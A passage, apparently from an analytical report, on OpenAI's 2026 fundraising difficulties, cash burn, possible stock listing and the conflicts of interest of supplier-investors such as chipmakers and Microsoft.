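| 30 October | Fundraising target cut from $30 billion or more to about $20 billion | Financial Times | OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the round |
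| By 7 November | $11 billion secured | Reuters | One anonymous source |
| 1 December | Cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 | The Information | People familiar with OpenAI's finances |
| 1 December | Difficulty raising the rest of the $20 billion | Financial Times | Six people familiar with the fundraising |

The $11 billion would cover about three months of cash burn at the average 2026 rate. But even the reduced valuation was 47% higher than the $852 billion valuation in March. Investors who pay that much more are mostly bargaining over the price rather than rejecting the strategy.

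OpenAI also plans to borrow, although it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes debt expensive. It could also raise money from new shareholders through a stock market listing. In September, Sam Altman said that, given concerns about AI safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December, two investors thought the company might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved.

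The evidence that executives changed course is mixed. Greg Brockman sent staff his memo on revenue two days after the reports of funding trouble, and wrote that a listed company would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics", according to Constantin. That looks like a response to investor pressure, but OpenAI had been turning towards business customers since March, when money was plentiful, so investors' reluctance may only have reinforced an existing strategy. OpenAI's spending also accelerated in the second half of the year, even as the funding round ran into trouble.

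Investor pressure also favours revenue over caution. Investors who want a quick return have little reason to reward a company for delaying a dangerous model, so tighter funding could make such a delay harder to afford.

### Investors who profit from the spending

A supplier may keep funding a strategy that other investors would refuse to support. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends all the money on the chipmaker's products. If half the price is profit, the chipmaker earns $5 billion from the sale. If the shares then lose half their value, the chipmaker breaks even, while another investor who put in the same amount loses $5 billion.

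This example assumes that the chipmaker could not have sold those chips to someone else. When chips are scarce, other customers would buy them, so the chipmaker gains much less by funding one customer. The conflict of interest grows when demand weakens. In December 2026, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for NVIDIA's chips.

Suppliers also have a lot to lose if a large customer fails, and they understand the cost of compute better than most funds do. *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) describes Microsoft as both OpenAI's partner and its landlord. As a landlord, Microsoft would want OpenAI to be able to pay for many years. But suppliers use their influence to protect their own sales. According to The Irish Times, Microsoft has indicated that it will sue if OpenAI's $50 billion partnership with Amazon infringes Microsoft's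 exclusive cloud deal. Such a lawsuit could restrict OpenAI's choice of suppliers without making its spending more prudent.

Directors who want to know how investors judge their strategy should therefore look separately at the money from investors who sell the company nothing. These investors supplied at most $42 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March round. That maximum is almost four times what OpenAI had secured from all investors in its new round by early November.
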